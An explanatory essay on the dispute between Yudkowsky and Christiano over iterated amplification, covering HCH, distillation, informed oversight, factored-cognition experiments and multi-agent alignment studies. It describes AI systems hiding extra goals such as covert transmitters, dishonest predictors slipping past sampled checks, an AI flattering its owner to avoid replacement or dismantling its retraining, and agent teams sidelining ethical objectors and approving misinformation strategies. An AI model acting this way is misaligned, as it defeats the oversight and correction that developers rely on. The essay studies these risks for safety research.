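# The Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute over iterated amplification

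## What Christiano proposed and why Yudkowsky objected

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, a method for training powerful AI in small steps. A person works on a hard task with the help of many copies of a weak AI assistant. A new assistant then learns to do quickly what the whole group did slowly, and the person starts again with copies of the new one. Christiano hopes that assistants trained this way can become far more capable than any human and still try to help the people they work for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that they would keep trying to help through either the group work or the training of the new assistant.

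Yudkowsky wrote his objections on 16 March 2018, almost without editing, and published them that May with Christiano's replies between his paragraphs. He warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the plan. His general complaint was that he could not find a complete setup in which all the parts worked at once, because answering one of his worries seemed to make another worse. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but said that Yudkowsky's account of his views did not match his current beliefs.

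Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, a move he explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Yudkowsky has turned to public argument. He co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues for drastic government action, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares.

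Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that loses its owner money by misreading a contract can be aligned in this sense, but one that flatters its owner to avoid replacement is not. He said in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, that he now mostly used the term "intent alignment" because MIRI applied "aligned" to an AI that produces good outcomes, a definition he rejects. "Corrigibility" is the disposition to keep operators informed and in control, and to accept correction from them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) describes it as alignment together with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough, and Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

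### Two steps, repeated

The proposal starts from a trade-off that Cotra (2018) describes in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. An AI rewarded for the results it brings about may discover strategies that no human would have found. But the reward only approximates what people want, and the strategy that scores best on a slightly wrong reward can be disastrous. Training the AI to copy a human expert lowers that risk but limits it to roughly what the expert can do.

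Christiano's way round this is to give the expert help. Call the human overseer H, and the assistant after n rounds A[n]. *Amplification* produces a more capable system, Amplify(H, A[n]), in which H solves a task with the help of many copies of A[n]. *Distillation* trains one faster model to reproduce what that slow system does, or to win its approval. Each round is then

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

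H is the same human throughout, and only the assistants change.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the motivation for iterated amplification with the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. An AI that imitated human judgement would inherit its faults, and one that learned from the long-term health of real transit systems would need ten years for each new data point.

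In round one, H splits the question into three: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of A[0] give crude answers. H weighs them, which takes value judgements as well as facts, such as how much extra waiting is worth accepting to save a million, and reaches a slightly better verdict than one copy of A[0] would have reached alone. H and the copies also work through many other questions, including the cost question by itself, which H splits into construction, upkeep and disruption to the city. Training on all these questions and answers produces A[1], which answers each of them directly.

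In round two, H returns to the transit question and splits it the same way. The copy of A[1] that receives the cost question now answers about as well as H did with three helpers, because A[1] learned from that work. H's new verdict therefore draws on three answers that each reflect a further split, and A[2] learns to give that verdict in a single step. If every question splits into three and training loses nothing, A[1] stands in for one human judgement, A[2] for four, A[3] for thirteen and A[10] for 29,524, though each is still a single model to run.

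As Christiano and colleagues state, the example works only if the training questions include the sub-questions. Beyond that, they require only a small improvement from each round. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one alone, the next assistant has something to learn from. They start with an agent that answers at random, so H at first works unaided. Cotra's summary instead starts with an assistant of nearly human ability. A reader commented beneath it that Christiano meant to correct this simplification. The difference matters because several of Yudkowsky's objections depend on how limited the helpers are.

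Cotra compares the procedure with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses the network to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. Unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, iterated amplification has no outside measure of whether its answer about the transit system was good. The only standard is how H splits questions and combines the answers.

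Christiano and colleagues tested whether such a loop can learn. They used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and replaced H with a hand-written program. Their agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 worked examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. So the loop can be stable and efficient without an outside score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems this way. The experiments could also hardly test alignment, since the hand-written program had no values for the agent to preserve.

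### The ideal that the scheme approximates

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the limit the process would reach if the rounds went on forever and training lost nothing. Zhu explains it through a man called Hugh, who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another, and so on down an endless tree of copies passing sub-questions to one another. By 2018, Christiano was using the name for a stronger version, in which the copies can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory. This lets them build up knowledge that no single copy has time to acquire.

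HCH is the standard for the trained AI, which should think roughly in ways that HCH would approve of. Nobody could run the full tree, and iterated amplification falls short of it in accuracy as well as size, because each assistant is a little less accurate than the group that taught it. The trained model also contains no tree. Christiano and colleagues discard the splits after training and expect the model to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But it also means that a proof of HCH's good behaviour would not by itself cover the trained model, which could reach the same answers by quite different reasoning. After many conversations with Christiano, Zhu admitted that he was still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of the agent's thinking.

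### More than imitation

Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that he normally pictured distillation as learning to do well on a reward that the overseer defines. Zhu says people commonly mistake iterated amplification for a chain of copies, in which an assistant is trained to imitate a group, a new group is built from the imitations, and another assistant is trained to imitate that group. The comparison with Go encourages this misconception. Yudkowsky also treats imitation as central in his summary. He was most interested in the idea that an exact copy of a good person would have that person's values, so the usual failures of training by reward would never arise. Christiano answered that he thought perfect imitation implausible and did not rely on it.

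In Zhu's account, imitation mainly gives each new agent a starting point, and most of the hope for alignment rests on other kinds of training. The overseer scores each action, say from one to five, by how good it looks at the time rather than by its eventual results. The argument for this is that human values are hard to learn in detail, but even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would object to attempts to kill or manipulate them. The overseer also rewards the agent for explaining its actions clearly, in as much depth as the overseer asks for.

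An agent could learn to look good and explain itself falsely, so the amplified system that trains it also audits it. The new agent, A[n+1], should be stronger than A[n] but much weaker than the amplified system, Amplify(H, A[n]), which should therefore be able to examine it. A full examination takes too many resources to perform every time, so the system picks cases at random and punishes any subversion severely, much as a tax authority deters fraud without reading every return. If it audits one case in a hundred and never misses a deception in those it audits, a penalty more than 99 times the gain makes the agent worse off on average for deceiving.

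The weak point is the assumption that the overseer "never misses". To notice what is wrong with an agent's output, a stronger overseer must have enough access to how the agent reached it. Christiano calls this problem *informed oversight*. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees the agent's explanations match its actual reasoning, and says only that honesty is probably the easiest way for the agent to earn reward.

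Developers would also train for worst-case behaviour, for example by having a "red team" invent situations that might prompt the agent to turn against its operators. A single failure might disable the people who would correct it, even if the agent behaves well on average.

This fuller description considerably weakens objections to imitation, but the scheme still depended on tools that did not exist in 2018. Christiano acknowledged this, saying he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could convince him that either informed oversight or reliable worst-case behaviour was impossible.

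### Safe, and as good as the alternative

Christiano wants AI that is both aligned and competitive, meaning that it does any given job about as well and as cheaply as an unaligned system would. Zhu illustrates why competitiveness matters with an arms race between two countries. If safe AI is much weaker or slower, the country that skips safety wins, and a safe design helps nobody. The goal is otherwise modest. Zhu stresses that the AI assistants would not by themselves prevent nuclear war or settle deep questions of philosophy, but would help people trying to do so.

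Christiano was therefore strict about how slow the scheme could be. One version that Yudkowsky had heard about seemed to run a million times slower than an ordinary system. Christiano agreed that this would be fatal and added that even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about the scheme but more lenient on this point, and could imagine living with a slowdown of around twenty to one. According to Cotra, the finished agent should meet the requirement when it runs, because it is just another trained model. She leaves open how many resources the training would take.

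Christiano suspects this is a real difference in aims. He told AI Impacts that people at MIRI are more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing, such as copying a strawberry without causing much other damage. For a task like that, it hardly matters whether a rival's AI could do it faster.

### Two research programmes

The dispute over iterated amplification reflects a broader disagreement about what safety researchers should work on. Christiano assumes that powerful AI will come from methods much like today's machine learning, and his programme, *prosaic alignment*, tries to align those methods. MIRI's older programme, *agent foundations*, studies ideal reasoners in the abstract. Soares and Fallenstein list its topics in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, including decision theory (what it means to choose well), logical uncertainty (how to assign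 odds to mathematical claims not yet proved) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself).

Christiano expected work on such topics to help a little, but he told Yudkowsky that it looked to him like procrastinating on the key difficulties. He argued that hidden bad behaviour in trained systems would be a problem for nearly any approach, and that abstract theory would avoid it only if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he thought would be a very serious handicap. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects amplification in favour of agent foundations, but it gives no reason to think that amplification works. Yudkowsky had not claimed that MIRI had a working alternative, and said he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI.

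Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned powerful AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. He thought only a very powerful system could imitate people closely enough to preserve their good character, and the builders would not yet have any reason to trust that system. Even so, he said he was excited by Christiano's thinking because proposals that directly addressed any part of the problem were rare, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use. Christiano did not see why overcoming all the obstacles would be as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

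The case for the scheme has the form of a proof by induction. If the first assistant is aligned and each round preserves alignment, the result is aligned at any level of ability. Each round must be very reliable, though. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, all of the first hundred rounds would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Christiano hopes for better odds because he expects a roughly corrigible AI to become more corrigible over time. Yudkowsky disputes this. He also disputes that aligned agents working together form an aligned group, and that a faster model stays aligned when it learns from that group.

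## Whether a group of aligned agents is itself aligned

Yudkowsky's case against amplification borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering notes in Chinese. His replies are fluent, though he understands none of them. Searle concluded that the room as a whole doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks it could, and argues that if the room can understand something the man doesn't, the man's wishes need not affect the replies. The man can't, for example, use the room to order the dish he would like.

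### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky once pressed Christiano on what a large amplified group would look like. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who each live for one day, route work to one another by phone number, and have no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but fair enough.

He starts from the premise that an agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands. A decent clerk will refuse to help poison a river if she knows that is the purpose of her work, but she won't refuse to add up a column of figures. Everyone in the bureaucracy has a task like adding up figures, and nobody knows what the group's output will do. Their good intentions therefore can't guide it, and the group might pursue something that all its members would reject. Permission to break the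 rules wouldn't help them, because they wouldn't know when to use it.

Yudkowsky said that aligned parts are not enough to guarantee an aligned whole, and asked what further assumption Christiano was relying on. He didn't say that the group must turn out badly, and this argument doesn't show that it must. The premise that nobody understands the whole is more plausible for some groups than for others. In the transit example, H reads the original question and weighs three answers to it, so one person has an overview. The bureaucracy is a better analogy for a very deep tree, or for a task that depends on ideas H could not follow.

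Yudkowsky's test case is a task of the second kind. Each agent is bright but starts its one day knowing only arithmetic, and by the end it can just about understand algebra. A long sequence of such agents must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without computing the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian). He picked it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design, let alone invent it.

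He could see two ways for the group to succeed anyway. Its members might carry out the steps of a smarter program without understanding it, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Or the group might amount to a search for outputs its members approve of, and he expected a search much smarter than its judges to learn to manipulate them. In both cases, the members' good intentions would not control the part of the system responsible for its intelligence.

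The one-day limit existed because developers could not collect enough training examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky also understood that the members would be less able than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for a day would ever learn to use fire or invent the wheel. He was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano.

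### Go with and without a score

Christiano had offered DeepMind's Go programs as a model of how amplification can work. Yudkowsky accepted the similarity but thought that the rules of Go, rather than amplification, kept those programs on course. The rules determine who has won, which provides an outside measure in every round of whether the program's moves are improving.

He asked readers to imagine a Go network without this measure. Its moves improve somewhat when it runs longer, so its builders train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps. They run the new network for another 200 steps and train again. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point no matter how long it ran, this procedure only reaches that point sooner, and the builders can't tell from the setup that progress has stopped.

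Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting the human think for as long as they liked. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time to think. That is a claim about human thinking, which the comparison with Go can't settle.

### Optimisation that nobody wants

Christiano also denied that he was arguing from aligned parts to an aligned whole. He attributed misalignment to optimisation pressures inside a system that push towards outcomes its operators don't want. He hoped to build weak agents without these pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. When a reader later accused him of claiming to have removed the pressures, he replied that removing them was the goal. He named several ways they might return, including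 the deliberate search a group needs to stay competitive and the selection of ideas as they spread from person to person.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has described how that selection could work in HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting people. Someone far down the tree ignores the question and sends back a message that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it on. Even if everyone in an enormous tree means well, the messages that reach the top will be the ones most likely to get passed on, whether or not they are true.

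Wei Dai, a computer engineer who is sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was relying too heavily on the failings of human organisations. Economists mostly trace those failings to people having different interests, and copies of one person would have the same interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about twenty people shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

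Christiano conceded Yudkowsky's central point that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that if they do, the scheme is back where it started. He thought their remaining disagreement was about whether hard thinking can be split into small tasks. He proposed looking for simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and trying them out. He expected groups to manage tasks that seemed harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

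In experiments of this kind, a group's failure at the task is evidence against Christiano. Success is harder to interpret, because the group may have used the sort of search he wants to exclude, and its answer alone won't show whether it did.

### Early experiments with programs and people

Christiano's reply relies on the *factored cognition* hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking in small pieces, each of which someone can solve without seeing the whole.

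One of the five tasks in the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues illustrates such splitting. The agent was given a shuffle of 64 items and had to predict an item's position after the shuffle was repeated, for example, 40 times. The program that stood in for H split this into two questions, first where the item would be after 20 shuffles and then where an item starting from there would be after another 20. The program had no access to the whole shuffle, but it could look up the effect of a single shuffle, and those answers were always correct.

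The agent learned the task even though no single step required a view of the whole. But the agent's programmers had supplied a process that led to the right answer, while Yudkowsky's Go network failed because it was speeding up a process that didn't.

The research non-profit Ought tried the idea on people. In its relay experiment, from September to November 2018, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each and then handed their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of a one-line bug that nobody found in their ten minutes. One player recalled doing best when a predecessor had left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

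The volunteers solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but few of them worked on each puzzle, and 15 puzzles never had a chain of more than five people. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, so it is hard to blame the result on splitting the work. The experiment did not test alignment, because a website checked the answers.

Ought's other trials were closer to Christiano's tree. Groups of seven to ten people answered reading questions from a college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of the work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Ought described all these trials as exploratory and judged that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

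In one of Ought's software prototypes, a programmer worked through two small expressions in a simple programming language by asking and answering questions, while the software recorded each step. The recorded steps were enough to evaluate any expression in the language. So in principle, a group that splits up its work can run any program. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, concluded that if such a group failed, it would be because it couldn't *find* the right program through short tasks. He admitted that he didn't know how a group could replace the months a student spends absorbing the first half of a mathematics textbook, which is very nearly Yudkowsky's example. The result is no comfort to Yudkowsky, because a group that can run any program can also run a dangerous one that none of its members understand.

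### Work that has to be done in order

The argument about splitting came up again in 2025 under AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. Clymer sketched a chain in which an AI simulation of Yudkowsky that works for three months builds one that works for six, and so on up to many decades. The three-month version might do this by running many copies of itself that together produce what a six-month version would.

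Wentworth replied that this cannot work in general. In some computations, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra workers hardly speed them up unless the number of workers grows exponentially. If the copies work one after another instead, each can pass on only what fits in its notes. Having every copy do something trivial, such as act as a single logic gate, would avoid both problems, but then we could no longer infer anything about the safety of the whole from the safety of the copies. Wentworth added that Ought had tried roughly this experiment and that it "did not work at all". That is harsher than Ought's own verdict, and Ought's data can't support so strong a claim.

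Clymer called the scheme "very suboptimal" and said he had chosen it because it was simple to discuss. He did not expect safety to scale efficiently that way. He expected people to use more ordinary means to train AI agents somewhat smarter than themselves, and those agents to find better methods later.

Wentworth's objection is weaker against Christiano's version. Christiano and colleagues had said in 2018 that copies could work in sequence, and that the group need only do slightly better than one copy. Distillation then turns several steps into one, so the next round can go deeper. But this requires a shortcut that the model can learn. The shuffling task has one, since anyone who knows the effect of 20 shuffles can get to 40 in two steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for applying a modern encryption-style scrambling function a million times. It is still an open question how much of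 the thinking that matters resembles the shuffling task.

Long sequences are not a problem in themselves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and they gave each move to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For every move they sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and they threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. If each vote is right with probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

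p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, taking a single vote per move would leave practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would raise that chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9 per cent. The actual run had no errors.

This is an impressive demonstration of reliability, and it shows that narrow notes can be enough when the state of the work fits in a few lines. But Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy into every prompt to test execution separately from insight. So their million copies, much like Searle's man with his rule book, can follow a bad procedure as well as a good one.

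Voting also helps only when most votes are right. If 60 per cent of the copies favour the wrong answer, and voting stops once one answer leads by three, the wrong answer wins 77 per cent of the time. Voting therefore cancels out random slips but makes errors from a shared flaw in judgement more likely.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, are better evidence for Christiano's optimism about thinking time. They solve harder problems when they are allowed more steps, and the best of them now do mathematics well beyond Yudkowsky's example. However, developers train them largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as a correct number or a program that passes its tests. Clymer expects most of the abilities of future agents to come from similar training, followed by some fine-tuning on tasks that are harder to check.

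In Yudkowsky's contrast, these models are like AlphaGo because they have a score. Their success doesn't show that a system can keep improving when the only standard is a person's judgement of how to split a question and combine the answers. Rewarding correct answers also favours any line of thought that leads to them, which is a form of the pressure Christiano hoped to avoid. We can learn little from a correct answer about what other goals the model may have.

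### Groups of individually safe models

The most direct evidence on Yudkowsky's claim about groups comes from Anthropic. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to single AI agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs, such as helping a bank raise profits from its loans, modelled on cases in which US regulators had punished companies. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles from a collection that included fake stories and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. In all 12, a business goal conflicted with the standards of conduct that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

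With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on conduct. On the consulting jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale, partly because they refused more often. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical.

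The transcripts match Yudkowsky's first premise fairly closely. Single agents saw the whole job and always considered its ethics. In the teams, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections, did their part without raising any. The team tended to overlook whatever the manager left out of a sub-task. This is awkward for factored cognition, which requires sub-tasks that make sense without knowledge of the whole job.

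The teams also had problems that Christiano and colleagues had hoped copies would avoid. In 2018 Christiano's group argued that copies trained only to solve the problem in front of them would have no politics or conflicting interests to manage. Some of the consulting agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical objections and then dropped them from their emails. In one of the news projects, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did so without comment, although it had written a more balanced method itself. These cases seem to strengthen Wentworth's point about start-ups.

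In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues simulated the spread of opinions among AI agents and found that conformity can push a population of individually aligned agents into a misaligned state that persists. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint et al. found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or reverse a model's preference, and that the effect doesn't grow in proportion to group size.

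None of these researchers tested iterated amplification. The teams in Shen and colleagues' study had no trusted human to split the work and combine the results, and their tasks rewarded cutting corners. A careful H might write the missing constraints into every sub-question, at least in the early rounds, before copies of the assistant start doing some of the splitting.

The results also varied with the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the work with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed at 0.14. Yudkowsky was right that a group doesn't automatically inherit the alignment of its members. Christiano's project remains possible because better members can sometimes close the gap,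 but nobody can yet predict on which tasks they will.

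## Whether a trained copy keeps the alignment of the original

Even if a group of assistants works safely together, developers still have to train a single faster model on what the group does. They can check that model's output much more easily than the reasons behind it. Yudkowsky called the resulting problem "X-and-only-X" in his 2018 post, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

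### A program that does something extra

Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program on scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the AI for short solutions. But the AI might write a program that solves cubes and also manipulates the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals. This program would pass every test. Solving the cube is X, and emitting the signals is a hidden extra, Y. The developers want a program designed for X and nothing else, but they can't write a simple test for that because they can't list every possible Y.

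Yudkowsky didn't think this problem was unsolvable, but he thought it gave careless teams a head start, since they could train on the test for X and stop there. He found it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together take a careful team two more years. Christiano described the source of the problem slightly differently. In his view, training optimises the AI only for X, but the resulting AI may itself be pursuing Y, and its actions then serve both.

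Exact imitation, the idea that most interested Yudkowsky, would avoid the problem. A decent programmer asked to write a cube solver doesn't add a transmitter, so an exact copy of her wouldn't either. Yudkowsky thought some people were aligned enough to copy, and named Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman. He said he was more or less willing to see such a person given "the keys to the universe", because he would expect to get them back.

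### How exact the copy has to be

Copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It's easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to copy a whole person, with no hidden differences, would probably be smarter than anyone alive. The builders would need this superintelligence before they could start amplifying anything, so they couldn't use amplification to make it safe. They also couldn't let it choose what to ask the people it was learning from, so it would have to learn from a fixed set of examples. Yudkowsky already doubted that the builders could collect enough of them.

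A less exact copy needs a less powerful learner, but its safety then depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought a copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller would be fairly safe from hidden transmitters, provided the builders knew for sure that this was the only difference. A copy known only to pass a Turing test would give no such assurance, because it could differ from a human in any way that people fail to notice. He also expected the guarantee to disappear quickly if the copy's output was only numerically close to the person's, since a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes.

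Christiano didn't rely on perfect imitation. He would accept a copy that was much worse than the original at its work and made many mistakes, such as losing files, as long as it never searched for outcomes its operators didn't want. This is close to Yudkowsky's example of a duller copy of Christiano, but with a larger gap in ability. He and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree about which copies would be safe, but disagree about whether anyone could tell that a trained model is one of them.

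### Catching a dishonest predictor

Christiano once suggested training a million predictors of human behaviour, varied enough that at least one would happen to have faithful prediction as its only goal. When the predictors disagreed, developers would compare their predictions with what a real person did and drop the ones that predicted badly.

Yudkowsky tried to work out how many checks this would take. He imagined a bureaucracy that sends a quadrillion messages, in which a dishonest predictor has to corrupt only a billion. It can therefore give false messages a probability of just one in a million, which leaves slightly less for what the person really writes. Each check multiplies its odds, relative to an honest predictor's, by 0.999999. After n checks they have shrunk to

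(1 − 10⁻⁶)^n ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

After a million checks, the dishonest predictor keeps about 37 per cent (1/e) of its original odds, and after seven million it keeps about one part in 1,100. That might be enough for a single predictor. But if a million such predictors guess at details that amount to coin flips, about a thousand will get ten in a row right and gain a lead of roughly 1,000 to one, which takes another seven million checks to cancel. Each check takes a person a day of thought, so the 14 million checks add up to about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected, without being sure, that developers would have to do this much work for every bad predictor they wanted to remove.

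Christiano's best guess was that a fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, though he didn't say how. Yudkowsky's figure depends on a dishonest predictor spreading its false messages so thinly that no single one is worth checking. If the predictor concentrated them, checks aimed at the disagreements would expose it much sooner.

By then, however, Christiano had become pessimistic about these ensembles for a different reason. He thought a million predictors were too few. In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems* (2018), where he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, he credited the researcher Jessica Taylor and people at MIRI with persuading him that singling out an honest predictor takes a fairly large amount of extra information. Each extra bit halves the share of predictors that are honest, and a million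 predictors cover only about 20 bits.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic therefore counts against a plan that Christiano no longer favoured, but it still illustrates well how little anyone learns about rare deception by sampling behaviour.

### What would have changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in amplification if he believed all of the following:

- Before an unaligned AI ends the world, developers can build AIs able to learn imperfect copies of people, and then copies of whole amplified groups.
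- Those copies reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
- Groups of copies are capable enough for a "pivotal act", meaning a single action that decisively improves the world's prospects, and their members' alignment governs what the group does. This remains true after another round of copying.
- Developers can either trust one AI to do the copying or find a safe way to combine many that they don't trust.

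He saw a problem with each half of the last condition. If developers could trust one AI that powerful, he asked why they wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. If they had to combine untrusted AIs, they would need a scheme that wasn't too slow, didn't rely on an already trusted AI as judge, and could work with only perhaps 100 vetted people. He would accept millions of people if someone showed him social and political arrangements he would trust with the job, but he didn't believe governments would manage it.

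Christiano replied that their disagreement was almost entirely technical and that needing a million people wouldn't in itself be a dealbreaker.

### An overseer that can see how the model works

Christiano's answer to X-and-only-X combines informed oversight with training for worst-case behaviour. The agent could, for example, share its internal parameters with a second model trained to explain what it does, which would give the overseer some insight into how the agent chose its actions. In the cube example, the overseer would need to learn that the agent's reasoning had involved radio signals when it arranged the program's use of memory. Developers could look for situations in which the agent would do serious harm. They might also prove that there are none, or understand the agent's internals well enough to see why it won't cause such harm.

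The overseer also has to reward the right things. Wei Dai notes in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA* that the writing on iterated amplification seemed to neglect the possibility that the reward itself would favor the wrong thing. Christiano acknowledged in *Prize for probable problems* that informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification worked quite well, most likely when the overseer has to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

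### Squiggles

In a comment under *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano seemed to assume that training for X produces X. He expected training to produce something that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles", meaning ordinary-looking inputs that trigger badly wrong behaviour. Image classifiers have this weakness, since tiny changes to a picture can make them mislabel it. Yudkowsky didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He also thought a powerful AI would keep running into them, because its search for good plans produces unusual inputs.

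Christiano answered that developers should train the model on the inputs that arise and keep retraining it as those inputs change. He guessed that large enough classifiers with enough data could resist altered pictures, and asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

Retraining can't help if the model's first serious error is to dismantle the retraining process. Christiano agreed that this was the harder problem and hoped to solve it with a wide safety margin. The model would have to stay well away from anything irreversible, but it wouldn't have to match human judgement in every detail. Another commenter objected that an AI helping to prevent nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, limited part of the job, because that goal affects all of its reasoning. Many small decisions could also go wrong in the same direction.

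Yudkowsky's deeper reason for pessimism comes from evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for spreading their genes, but they ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to spread their genes as widely as possible. Christiano replied that evolution involved no effort to prevent this, whereas developers can train a model on cases where the goal they want and its likely substitutes call for different actions. They can also supervise the model with another AI that is nearly as smart, and can try to find out what the model is anticipating. This is a fair answer to the analogy, which assumes a trainer that takes no precautions, but it doesn't show whether the precautions would be enough.

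### From good on average to never badly wrong

The most careful exchange about the overseer was also in the comments under the FAQ. Christiano wanted to guarantee that in every round the system performs well on average and never does anything incorrigible, meaning anything that undermines its operators' control. One commenter pointed out that an overseer could meet both guarantees and still miss a hidden flaw that distillation might introduce. The commenter thought the argument needed a third guarantee, that the overseer would detect such flaws.

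Christiano thought average performance was enough if the overseer had the right task. Developers would ask it for something like an input on which the new agent behaves badly, though he admitted that this literal request wouldn't work. If the overseer fails one time in ten, a tenth of the tests fail, which is different from the agent being dangerous on a tenth of its inputs. Developers can then run more tests. If each test independently misses a flaw 10 per cent of the time, ten tests will all miss it once in ten billion.

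The commenter's counterexample was an overseer that can find the flaws in every possible agent except the one it is actually checking. Christiano answered that such an overseer wouldn't be good on average, because about half of its work would be checking the current agent repeatedly.

The theory behind guarantees of "average" performance limits the total number of mistakes a learner makes over a long run, but not when it makes them. Christiano accepted that the overseer might get 1,000 answers wrong in a row. Developers would then need 1,001 runs, which he thought would still be a tiny fraction of training. Once an agent seemed safe, they could also freeze it and keep testing it for much longer.

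The commenter also worried about mistakes that appear only after release, when AIs may work too fast for people to correct them. Christiano conceded that this could happen with any trained system. He was fairly optimistic that the human's part could be reduced to small, simple questions or removed altogether, and put the chance of this above 50 per cent if amplification worked at all.

Christiano's reply turns an average-case guarantee into a much stronger one, but only if the overseer is good at the task. Developers would have trouble knowing whether it is, because nothing reveals the flaws it misses. In Christiano's scheme, the amplified system grades a random sample of its assistants' work, so a blind spot they share with it could survive any number of repetitions. Christiano acknowledged that if the amplified system can't do this checking, "then we are just screwed anyway".

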